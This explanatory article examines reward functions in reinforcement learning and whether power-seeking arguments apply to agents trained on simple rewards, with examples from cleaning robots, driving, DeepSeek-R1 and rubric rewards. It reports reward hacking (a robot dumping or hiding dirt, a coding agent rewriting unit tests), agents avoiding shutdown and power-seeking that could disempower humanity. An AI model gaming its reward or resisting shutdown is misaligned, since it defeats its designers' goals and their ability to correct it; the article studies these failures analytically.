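# Simple reward functions and worst-case arguments about goal-directed AI agents

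## Reward functions, trained agents and the argument at issue

Reinforcement learning is a method of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The reward function is the rule that assigns a numerical score to what the agent does or brings about. In practice this rule is often short. An agent that plays Pac-Man gains points when it eats dots, and an agent that writes software may gain them when its code passes tests. These rules capture only part of what the designers want, and some researchers argue that a very capable agent could do catastrophic harm while earning an excellent score. Part of their case rests on theorems, and researchers disagree about whether those theorems apply to agents that learn from such short rules.

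### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a compact version. At every step, the world is in one of finitely many states. The agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. The reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action based on what has happened so far.

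To compare policies one needs a total. The discounted return of a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps late is worth about 0.35 of a point now. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, whatever the agent earns in the first few steps stops mattering, and what counts is the average reward per step over the long run.

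Real agents seldom see the whole state and must act on observations, such as a camera image. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, uses the running example of a cleaning robot that sees only part of the office it is supposed to clean. Designers are limited in the same way, because they can reward only what some instrument registers. The paper points out that a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

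A feature is a measurable property of a state that reward may depend on, such as the number of messes in view. A featurized reward depends on the state only through a list of features. It is often a weighted sum, such as one that adds points for each clean square and subtracts points for each unit of electricity used.

### A cleaning robot that makes its own dirt

Russell and Norvig (1995) warned in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence*, for decades the standard textbook, that an agent judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning. Teachers still use the example. In *Agents* (2022), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, a vacuum cleaner earns one point per square cleaned, so it can repeatedly dump its dirt and clean it up again.

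Suppose the floor holds four units of dirt. At each step the robot can collect one unit, dump one unit back, or wait. The designers want a clean floor, so the "true reward", which stands in for their goal, would give one point for every step that ends with the floor clean. Checking whether the floor is clean is harder than weighing the dustbag, as Russell and Norvig remark, so the designers instead use a proxy reward of one point per unit collected. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and compare two policies that both start by collecting the four units. The first then waits forever, while the second alternates between dumping a unit and collecting it.

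| | Clean, then wait | Clean, then dump and collect |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, discounted | 3.44 | 6.55 |
| Proxy reward, average per step | 0 | 0.5 |
| True reward, discounted | 7.29 | 3.84 |
| True reward, average per step | 1 | 0.5 |

The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. The dumping policy is optimal for the proxy. After the initial four units, every further collection requires an earlier dump, so no policy can have collected more by any given step. Earning high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal is called reward hacking.

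The obvious fix, which also appears in the Washington slides, is to penalize dumping. In this example any penalty above 0.9 points works, because dumping now lets the robot earn one point a step later, which is worth 0.9 points now. But this penalty covers only dumping, so if the robot can tip over a plant pot and collect the soil, that needs another penalty.

### How reward changes a network

The calculation above assumed an optimal policy. In practice, an agent has a neural network, and a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a small network on a task close to the textbook one. The world is a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one containing a disposal bin. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt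 with a rug. A cheap sensor supplies the proxy reward by counting the cells that do not look dirty, so a covered cell counts as much as a clean one. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin, and the robot never receives it.

The network, a deep Q-network, takes in the state and estimates the discounted return that will follow each action. At first the robot acts at random, and over 300 practice episodes it shifts towards choosing the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm compares each estimate with what then happened. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for covering a dirty cell. The robot covers it, the sensor count rises by 1, and the network's best estimate for the new state is 0.4. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a better prediction would have been $1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 1.38$, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the prediction nearer to 1.38. (Osei also added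 a small bonus for approaching the next target, of a form known to leave the optimal policy unchanged.) Other algorithms, including those commonly used for language models, skip the estimates and directly raise the probability of actions that came before high reward. Neither kind of algorithm uses the true reward in its updates.

After 500 episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, but it had used the rug twice and delivered nothing to the bin. The preprint's figures are slightly inconsistent, since a rise from the starting count of 20 to 23 means three cleared cells and its tally for the same run has two, but this does not affect the finding that the robot made no deliveries. The result comes from a single trained agent on one fixed layout, in a world built to contain the loophole. However, the sensor's failure to distinguish honest behavior from cheating is not specific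 to that layout. Across 20 random layouts, Osei's hand-written honest policy averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries, while a hand-written cheat scored 24.0 and delivered nothing.

### The argument from proxies to power

A rug over some dirt is no catastrophe. The argument that runs from such cases to serious danger has many versions, and its core fits in four steps:

1. Designers specify proxies.
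2. Training yields an agent that competently pursues the proxy, or some other goal.
3. Under most such objectives, or under the worst of them, competent pursuit means gaining power or ruining what the objective omits.
4. So trained agents will tend to gain power or ruin what their objectives omit.

Fuller versions of the argument add premises about the world the agents operate in. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version as the leading one. Its additional premises are that powerful agents will become feasible by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that their pursuit of power will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity.

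The usual argument that designers specify proxies is that people value too many things to write them all down. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but specifies a reward that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that supervision is also limited by time, computing power and how many aspects of a system anyone can monitor, and concludes that designers might always rely on proxies that are easy to define and measure. A reward learned from examples is still a proxy, because a reward model (a neural network that learns from human or AI judgements to output a reward) only approximates what the judges want.

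The claim about training covers two ways an agent can miss the intended goal. It may pursue the proxy faithfully, like the robot with the rug, or it may learn a goal that was merely correlated with reward during training. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, in surroundings full of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. The premise also requires the agent to be competent and goal-directed, meaning that it selects actions for their effect on outcomes and adapts when circumstances change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects people to build such agents on purpose, since a system that carries out complex plans can replace human labour. He also describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that skill at choosing means does not guarantee any particular end.

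Premise 3 combines two dangers. The first, power-seeking, comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things are useful for a very wide range of goals. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if it is switched off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to stay on, and a similar reason to acquire money, information and computing power. The second danger can arise even if the agent has no interest in power. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a system whose objective is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, with no mention of the patients. The system induces tumours in every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

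A worse conclusion requires a stronger version of premise 3. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it, because it may also care about the downsides of pursuing it. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank, even though money would further many of his goals. An agent that does pursue some power may stop far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the catastrophic conclusion requires the premise that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

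### Worst-case, most-case and average-case claims

The phrase "under most such objectives, or under the worst of them" combines two logically different claims. Suppose a robot at a fork can go left and switch off permanently, or go right into a hall and then settle permanently in either the kitchen or the study. The robot aims to maximize its average reward over time, so only the state it ends up in matters.

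A worst-case claim is about what at least one reward function leads to. If the outcome the designers most dread is a robot in the study, the true reward with its sign reversed will send it there. Theorists use the expected return of a policy that minimises the true reward as a reference point, called the worst-case value. Marklund and colleagues object that this describes a malicious agent, whereas the common worry is about an indifferent one. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to the animals without setting out to torture them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns this kind of indifference. It covers every incomplete proxy in their model, not just the worst one, but only in worlds that meet certain conditions, including that the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

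Most-case claims are based on counting reward functions. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three resting places in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is in the kitchen or the study, so the robot goes right and keeps its options open. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by reassigning its values among the states. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves, for a large class of environments, that at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour the option-preserving choice as favour the alternative. Leaving ties aside, this means that at least half of each orbit favours preserving options, which is what "most" means in the theorem.

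An average-case claim also needs a probability distribution over reward functions. If the reward of each resting place is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 1/2 on average and the better of the two rooms is worth 2/3. Turner and colleagues measure power by averages of this kind, and in one of their examples the dead end and the state with a choice of two have these same values. Tarsney likewise imagines an agent with randomly generated goals, to represent ignorance of what the agent wants, and requires the distribution to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the values of two outcomes must leave the probability unchanged.

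Under a symmetric distribution, a most-case result also holds for probabilities. Four of the six reward functions send the robot right, so it goes right with probability 2/3. Under other distributions, a most-case result may not carry over. Suppose the designers want a robot that switches itself off, and 95 times in 100 they write one of the two reward functions that put the 3 on the left. The robot then goes right only 5 times in 100.

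### What simplicity takes away and what it adds

Alexander Turner, the theorems' lead author, raised this objection to his own work in 2022. The argument about "most" reward functions assumes that people who might specify one reward function could just as easily specify any reshuffling of it. Turner wrote that they would not, because designers in practice base rewards on observed features, such as dots eaten, touchdowns scored or a Rubik's cube solved. A typical reshuffling gives one state a high reward and its neighbour a low one, with no simple rule behind the difference. Nobody can set the rewards independently for each state in an environment with a trillion states.

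Suppose the cleaning robot's floor has ten squares, each clean or dirty, which makes 1,024 states, and the reward is the number of clean squares. The orbit of this reward function has more than $10^{800}$ members. Exactly 32 of them depend only on the number of clean squares. A few others follow another short rule, such as rewarding a chequerboard pattern of dirt, but there are too few short rules to describe more than a tiny fraction of the orbit. A theorem about at least half of the orbit could therefore hold even if all 32 were exceptions.

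Turner and colleagues had already seen part of this. They concede in a footnote that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they thought it might still be hard to find the members that give no bad incentive to seek power. In 2022 Turner worked out conditions under which versions of the theorems hold for featurized rewards.

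The objection bears on the danger from power and on the counting theorems. For the danger from omission, simplicity looks more like the problem than the solution. A reward that depends on two features leaves out everything else. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this omission causes the damage, because resources are limited and an optimiser gains by shifting them from attributes the reward omits to those it includes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use information theory to raise a similar worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how many bits about the designer's preferences a proxy must carry for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. Under their assumptions, which include a probability distribution over preferences and environments, the number is prohibitively large, and a count of clean squares carries very few bits. They grant that most reward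 hacking on record has been benign and that designers can usually patch a failure once they find it. They worry about an agent so capable that the list of possible failures is too long to patch in advance.

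## How simple the reward functions used in practice are

Turner's objection depends on the claim that designers in practice reward a few observed features. Pac-Man's points fit this description, but the rewards used to train current language models fit it less obviously, because some of them are computed by neural networks with billions of parameters. Whether such a reward is simple depends on which of at least three meanings of "simple" is used.

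### Few features, short programs, few free numbers

A reward function can be simple because it depends on few features. For example, a reward function that adds points for clean squares and subtracts points for electricity use depends on two.

It can also be simple because a short program computes it. The length of the shortest such program is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. For a reward function $r$ and a programming language $U$,

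$$K_U(r) = \min \{\, \text{length}(p) : \text{program } p, \text{ run in } U, \text{ outputs } r(s) \text{ for every state } s \,\}.$$

The result depends on the language. If a language $V$ can run $U$'s programs through an interpreter that is $c$ bits long, then $K_V(r) \le K_U(r) + c$. The constant $c$ is the same for every $r$, so the choice of language hardly matters for very complex functions, but it can matter more than anything else for short rules. Counting the dots that Pac-Man has eaten takes one line in a language with access to the game's memory, and many more in a language with access only to the pixels on the screen. Simplicity priors, which are probability distributions that favour reward functions with short programs, use this definition of simplicity.

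Finally, a reward function can be simple because its designer had few numbers to set, such as the weights in a weighted sum. Counting these numbers measures simplicity only if they have limited precision, since the digits of a single number with unlimited precision could encode a separate reward for every state.

A reward can be simple in one of these three senses without being simple in the others. A reward that depends only on the time of day, but gives a different, arbitrary amount for each minute, has one feature and 1,440 free numbers. No program much shorter than the full list computes it. A second reward applies a cryptographic hash to a description of the cleaning robot's floor and gives one point if the result is even. A cryptographic hash is a function whose output changes unpredictably when any part of the input changes. This program is short and has no free numbers, but the reward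 depends on every square of the floor, and neighbouring states can get different rewards with no pattern a person could see. A third reward multiplies the output of an already trained neural network by one adjustable weight, so it has a single free number but an enormous program.

### Counting the rewards a designer can choose

Suppose an environment has $n$ states and each state earns either 0 or 1. A designer who can decide separately for each state has $2^n$ reward functions to choose from. If the reward may depend only on $k$ yes/no features, the choice shrinks. The features sort the states into at most $2^k$ groups, one for each combination of answers, and all the states in a group must earn the same reward. The designer therefore decides once per group, which leaves at most

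$$2^{2^k}$$

reward functions. The number can be lower because some combinations never occur, such as a clean floor with a dirty doorway. The number of states no longer appears in the formula.

The cleaning robot's ten squares have 1,024 possible states, so there are $2^{1024}$ yes/no rewards, or about $10^{308}$. Only 256 of these depend solely on whether three particular squares are clean. In an environment with a trillion states, the number of yes/no rewards has about 300 billion digits, but three features still allow at most 256. Features restrict the designer only if there are few of them. With all ten squares as features, the formula gives $2^{2^{10}} = 2^{1024}$, which is all the yes/no rewards.

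The bound also assumes that the list of features is fixed in advance. Without that assumption, it rules out no yes/no reward, because every such reward depends on a single feature, namely whether the state is one of those that earn a point. In practice, designers can use only the features that their sensors and existing code supply. Measuring simplicity by program length avoids the need for a fixed list. In any language, there are fewer than $2^L$ programs shorter than $L$ bits, so fewer than $2^L$ rewards can be written that briefly. At 8 bits per character, fewer than one in $10^{67}$ of the robot's yes/no rewards have a program under 100 characters. Which rewards these are depends on the language.

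### Scores, and rewards that engineers write by hand

Game scores are simple in every sense, at least for someone who has the game. The game's programmers have already written code that detects when a dot is eaten or a race is won, so the agent's designer only has to read the score.

Engineers who train a car to drive must choose the features themselves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten reward functions are sums of three to five terms. Another is for a car in a racing video game, and its simplest version is the car's speed along the track. The last has three terms for ordinary steps and a separate list of rewards for the end of a drive.

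All of these reward functions fit on a few lines, but a single term can depend on a lot of other code. One reward function penalizes the difference between the car's speed and a "desired speed", which other code calculates from nearby traffic lights and obstacles. That code uses information from the simulator that the car doesn't receive during testing.

A short list also leaves out many outcomes. Knox and colleagues name eight kinds that a driving reward might have to cover, including fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and obedience to the law. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward includes hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of measuring only what the drive achieves. Adding such hints, which researchers call reward shaping, can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is optimal unless designers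 use one of the known safe methods.

The auditors then compared the total rewards for different drives under nine of the ten reward functions, the ones with enough information to do so. Seven of the nine give a higher total to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The other two rank parking above such a drive, but still favor driving when the risk of a crash is far too high. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 point for reaching the far side and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step of a fifth of a second. A car that stays put until a 20-second limit loses 1 point. A car that drives and gets across with probability $p$ scores about $p - 10(1-p)$ on average, ignoring the small deductions for time, and this exceeds $-1$ whenever $p$ is above 9/11. So driving scores higher than staying put even if nearly one crossing in five ends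 in a crash. None of the nine reward functions requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

Often a reward function includes the right feature but gives it the wrong weight. The paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator, used a reward that gives 1 point per metre of progress and, by the audit's account of the units, subtracts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. A collision also ends the drive, so the car gets no later reward. The audited systems are research prototypes from 2021 or earlier and are no guide to the cars now on the road. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the audit's eight checks, which people must do by hand.

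Designers usually choose weights like these by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the numbers. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that 92% of the 24 experts it surveyed had too.

The same paper includes an experiment small enough that its states and reward functions can be counted. An agent moves around a grid of 16 cells with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A state is the agent's position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so there are 64 states. The reward may depend only on hunger and thirst, so it has four values, one for each combination. Allowing nine possible numbers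 for each value gives 6,561 reward functions, compared with about $10^{61}$ if every state could have its own value. Booth and colleagues discarded candidates that obviously rewarded the wrong thing and tested the remaining 5,196.

They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose the four numbers, some of them on a larger grid. The goal is already a valid reward function, with 1 point for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. Most had rated how good each situation was on its own, without considering how the points would add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

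Even reward values that work contain little information about the task. Booth and colleagues ranked the 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. A designer who tunes rewards by trial and error is therefore partly fitting them to the learning algorithm. Trial and error also eliminates rewards that lead to visibly bad behaviour, so the rewards that remain are not a random sample of the simple ones.

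### Answer keys and rubrics for language models

For language models, the reward most similar to a game score is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by comparing an answer with a reference answer or by running code against tests. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards as standard for mathematics and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on training the reasoning model of that name.

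DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, using a reward that was the sum of two equally weighted terms. For a mathematics question, the accuracy term is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a term equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

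The accuracy term depends on very little of a response. DeepSeek at first let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, there would be $10^{98{,}304}$ different responses of that length, and a yes/no reward could in principle assign yes or no to each one independently. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches, there are at most four possible reward functions, and two of them give the same reward whether or not it matches.

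The rule is short, but it needs an answer key. DeepSeek's training data includes 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences. With four to eight options per question, the key for the multiple-choice set alone takes 44,000 to 66,000 bits, which is only a few kilobytes but far longer than the rule. Designers can't choose the entries in the key freely, as they can weights, because scientific facts determine which option is right. They can choose which questions to include, but the available checks limit that choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

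Many requests have no reference answer to match. For these, developers have begun to use rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model, the judge, applies to each response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, and as many again in science. If $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

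$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. A response that meets only the essential and optional criteria earns 1.3 out of 2.0, a reward of 0.65. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, with negative weights for faults that a response gets credit for avoiding.

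For any one prompt, this is a standard featurized reward. Across all the prompts in one domain, it uses between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a simpler reward that applied one fixed list of criteria to every prompt. These criteria were generic, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. Models trained on the fixed list did worse, which the researchers attribute to the list leaving out the requirements and common mistakes specific to each prompt.

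There are too many criteria to write by hand, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models generate them from reference answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models propose criteria, and a further step merges the proposals into a checklist. A program checks the criteria that have a definite target, such as a number or a date, and the judge assesses only the "fuzzy" ones.

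The meaning of a fuzzy criterion depends on how the judge interprets it. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this by training the same small language model with five different judges while keeping the rubrics fixed. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about as large as the lowest-scoring model's gain from training. On a set of hard science questions, average accuracy across five training runs with different random seeds ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, depending on the judge.

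The judges also had different effects on style. Under one judge, the share of the model's responses that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to 97% after. The rubric was the same in every case, so the reward function must include the judge's parameters as well as the rubric's text. Liu and colleagues used the version of the method that had worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score. The judge therefore also determines how much each item in the rubric counts.

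### Reward models and written instructions

A reward model scores responses without a list of criteria. For general requests, such as creative writing and role-play, DeepSeek trained a reward model with the same architecture as R1, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, plus an extra output for the score.

The training data came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared two answers to each request four times, in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and made sure the preferred answers were not generally longer than the rejected ones. This left 66,000 pairs. A second reward model, for safety, learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

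DeepSeek-V3 compared answers by following about a page of instructions. It had to write its own answer first, then correct mistakes in the two answers and consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise. This is AI feedback guided by written principles, and it shows how much Kolmogorov complexity can depend on the language. In a language with DeepSeek-V3 as a built-in function, one could describe the reward model by its training procedure: that page of instructions, a set of requests and answers, and some training code. In an ordinary programming language, the description must also contain DeepSeek-V3.

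Measured by parameter count, a reward model is one of the most complex reward functions anyone has used, but it is still far simpler than a typical arbitrary assignment of rewards. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters can compute at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ different functions, whereas there are $2^{10^{98{,}304}}$ possible yes/no rewards over all those long responses. Training narrows the range much further, because it selects networks that agree with the judge's preferences on tens of thousands of examples, and those preferences follow recognizable qualities such as relevance.

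But the network's scores for responses unlike any in its training data are partly an accident of training, and they may follow no rule that a person would recognize. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

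In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards as three ways of compressing a rich goal into a single number. With human feedback, one score has to stand for many people's preferences in many contexts. AI feedback compresses another model's approximation of those preferences, including that model's blind spots. A verifiable reward depends only on the final result, not on how the model got there. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss of information to the evaluator's limited capacity, yes/no checks of outcomes, and limits on how much text the evaluator can take in. As a result, many different behaviours get the same score.

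### What a unit test accepts

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. Suppose a test calls a sorting function on the list 3, 1, 2 and gives a point if the function returns 1, 2, 3. The test fits on one line, and the reward depends on a single yes/no feature. A correct sorting function passes, but so does a function that always returns 1, 2, 3. If the agent can edit other files on the computer, it can also pass by rewriting the test. Wang and colleagues list this among the ways coding agents get around a reward.

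Whether code passes the test therefore depends on the programming language, the operating system, the file permissions and sometimes the hardware. DeepSeek's tests for competition problems check speed as well as correctness, so the same code might pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one. A complete definition of the reward as a function of the computer's state would have to include all of these details. The test looks short because the designer can run the code on an existing machine without describing how the machine works.

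Developers can make tests stricter. For several thousand competition problems, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate difficult inputs. It then used correct submissions to remove faulty test cases, and kept sets of cases that exposed the flaws in incorrect submissions. The resulting tests separate the correct and incorrect solutions that people had already submitted, but give less assurance about a solution unlike any of them.

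In all these cases, the reward depends on a measurement, not on the thing the designers wanted to measure. A football agent described as earning a point per touchdown earns it when software registers a touchdown. DeepSeek's language term is meant to make the model's reasoning readable, but it measures the share of words in the right language. A clear English explanation with five Chinese words in a hundred gets 0.95, while a hundred English words in random order get 1. For honest attempts at the task, the measurement and the goal may agree almost perfectly, which makes it easy for designers to describe the reward as if it depended on the goal itself.

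The grouping argument from the count also applies here. Whoever chooses the features also decides which differences between states cannot affect the reward. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that might get exactly the same score. When a reward has few features, the groups of states that receive the same reward are large, and larger groups can include more states that the designers would strongly object to rewarding.

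### What no reward over states can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express, however complex it is. A Markov reward function can give any number to each combination of state, action and next state, but it cannot depend on what happened earlier.

One way to define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and no others are. Suppose an agent moves between two states and can take action A or B in each. Its task is to choose a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable: A in the first state and B in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. But then always choosing A or always choosing B is optimal too, so no reward function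 can express this task.

A more natural example is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward function expresses this task. Abel and colleagues prove similar results for tasks defined as rankings of policies or of sequences of states and actions. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

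The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. This shows that such tasks are not rare. But people do not choose tasks at random, so the result is weak evidence about how often the tasks that designers care about are inexpressible. Some of the counterexamples are also artificial. In one, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes.

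One way around the limit is to put more into the state. If the state includes the agent's last move, the reward can depend on whether the agent repeats it. The other way is to use several reward numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this is enough to characterize any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. The first way is already standard for language models. The state is normally the whole text so far, so a reward at the end of a response can depend on everything the model wrote. These rewards leave things out mostly because developers don't measure them, not because a reward function couldn't express them.

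### How far the claim holds

| Reward | What it depends on | Program | What designers supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger and thirst in a grid | Two yes/no features | A few lines | Four numbers |
| Hand-written driving rewards | Mostly three to five terms | Short, given the simulator | The terms and their weights |
| Matching a reference answer | One match per question | Short, plus the answer key | Tens of thousands of questions and answers |
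| Rubrics | 7 to 20 criteria per prompt | Includes the judge | Generated criteria, weights and a choice of judge |
| Reward model | Potentially the whole response | Billions of parameters | Instructions and training examples |

The reward functions used in practice are simple in the sense that matters most for Turner's objection. They all come from a tiny part of the space of possible reward functions, and designers do not choose them by assigning rewards to states at random. This is true of both reward models and game scores.

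The stronger claim that practical rewards depend on a few features holds for games, the published driving rewards and each individual verifiable question. It does not hold for rubrics across a whole training set, and the features a reward model depends on are hard even to identify. Developers also have a reason to move away from short lists of features where they cannot check answers automatically, since the generic rubric did worse than the specific ones.

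Whether practical rewards have short programs depends on what the programmer can take for granted. A developer who already has a capable language model can specify the reward "score this response for helpfulness" in one line. Under a simplicity prior based on an ordinary programming language, the same reward has almost no probability, because its program has to include the language model that does the scoring. Whether the rewards used for language models count as simple can depend entirely on the choice of language, so anyone who appeals to the simplicity of practical rewards has to say which language they mean.

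## How a proxy reward comes apart from the intended goal

A reward can fail because it has too few features or because it measures a feature badly. The robot that dumps its dirt has the first fault, because its reward uses a correct dustbag reading but ignores the dirt dumped. The robot that hides dirt under a rug has the second, because Osei's sensor counts covered cells as clean.

Both failures are examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law does not explain why the collapse happens, and there are several quite different reasons.

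### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from the intended goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can contribute to the same failure.

Regressional Goodhart is what happens when people select on a noisy score. Suppose designers try a hundred cleaning policies for one night each and keep the one with the heaviest dustbag. The weight depends on how well the policy cleans and on how dirty the floor was that night, so the winner is probably a good cleaner that also got lucky. Write the score as $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the goal and $\varepsilon$ is noise, both measured from their averages. If they are independent and normally distributed with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, then

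$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m.$$

With equal variances, a policy whose bag was 4 kilograms above average should beat the average by only 2 kilograms on other nights.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart may be the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Manheim and Garrabrant say regressional Goodhart can't be avoided. Both views can be right, because the correction gives designers a realistic estimate of each policy's value, but if every score is equally noisy, it leaves the ranking unchanged and they pick the same policy as before. If the errors are normally distributed, harder selection still finds better policies, though not as good as their scores suggest. Other kinds of error can be worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with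 an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system outside the range where the designers observed the relationship between measure and goal. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among many human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. As long as the self-driving cars behave roughly like human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Training the cars to maximise average speed breaks this correlation and makes commutes longer than before.

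Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a measure can stop tracking the goal under selection. The measure may be too simple, perhaps because its designers preferred a simple one. For example, a straight line can fit a curve well over a short stretch, but it stops fitting when selection moves to where the curve bends. Or the relationship between the measure and the goal may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

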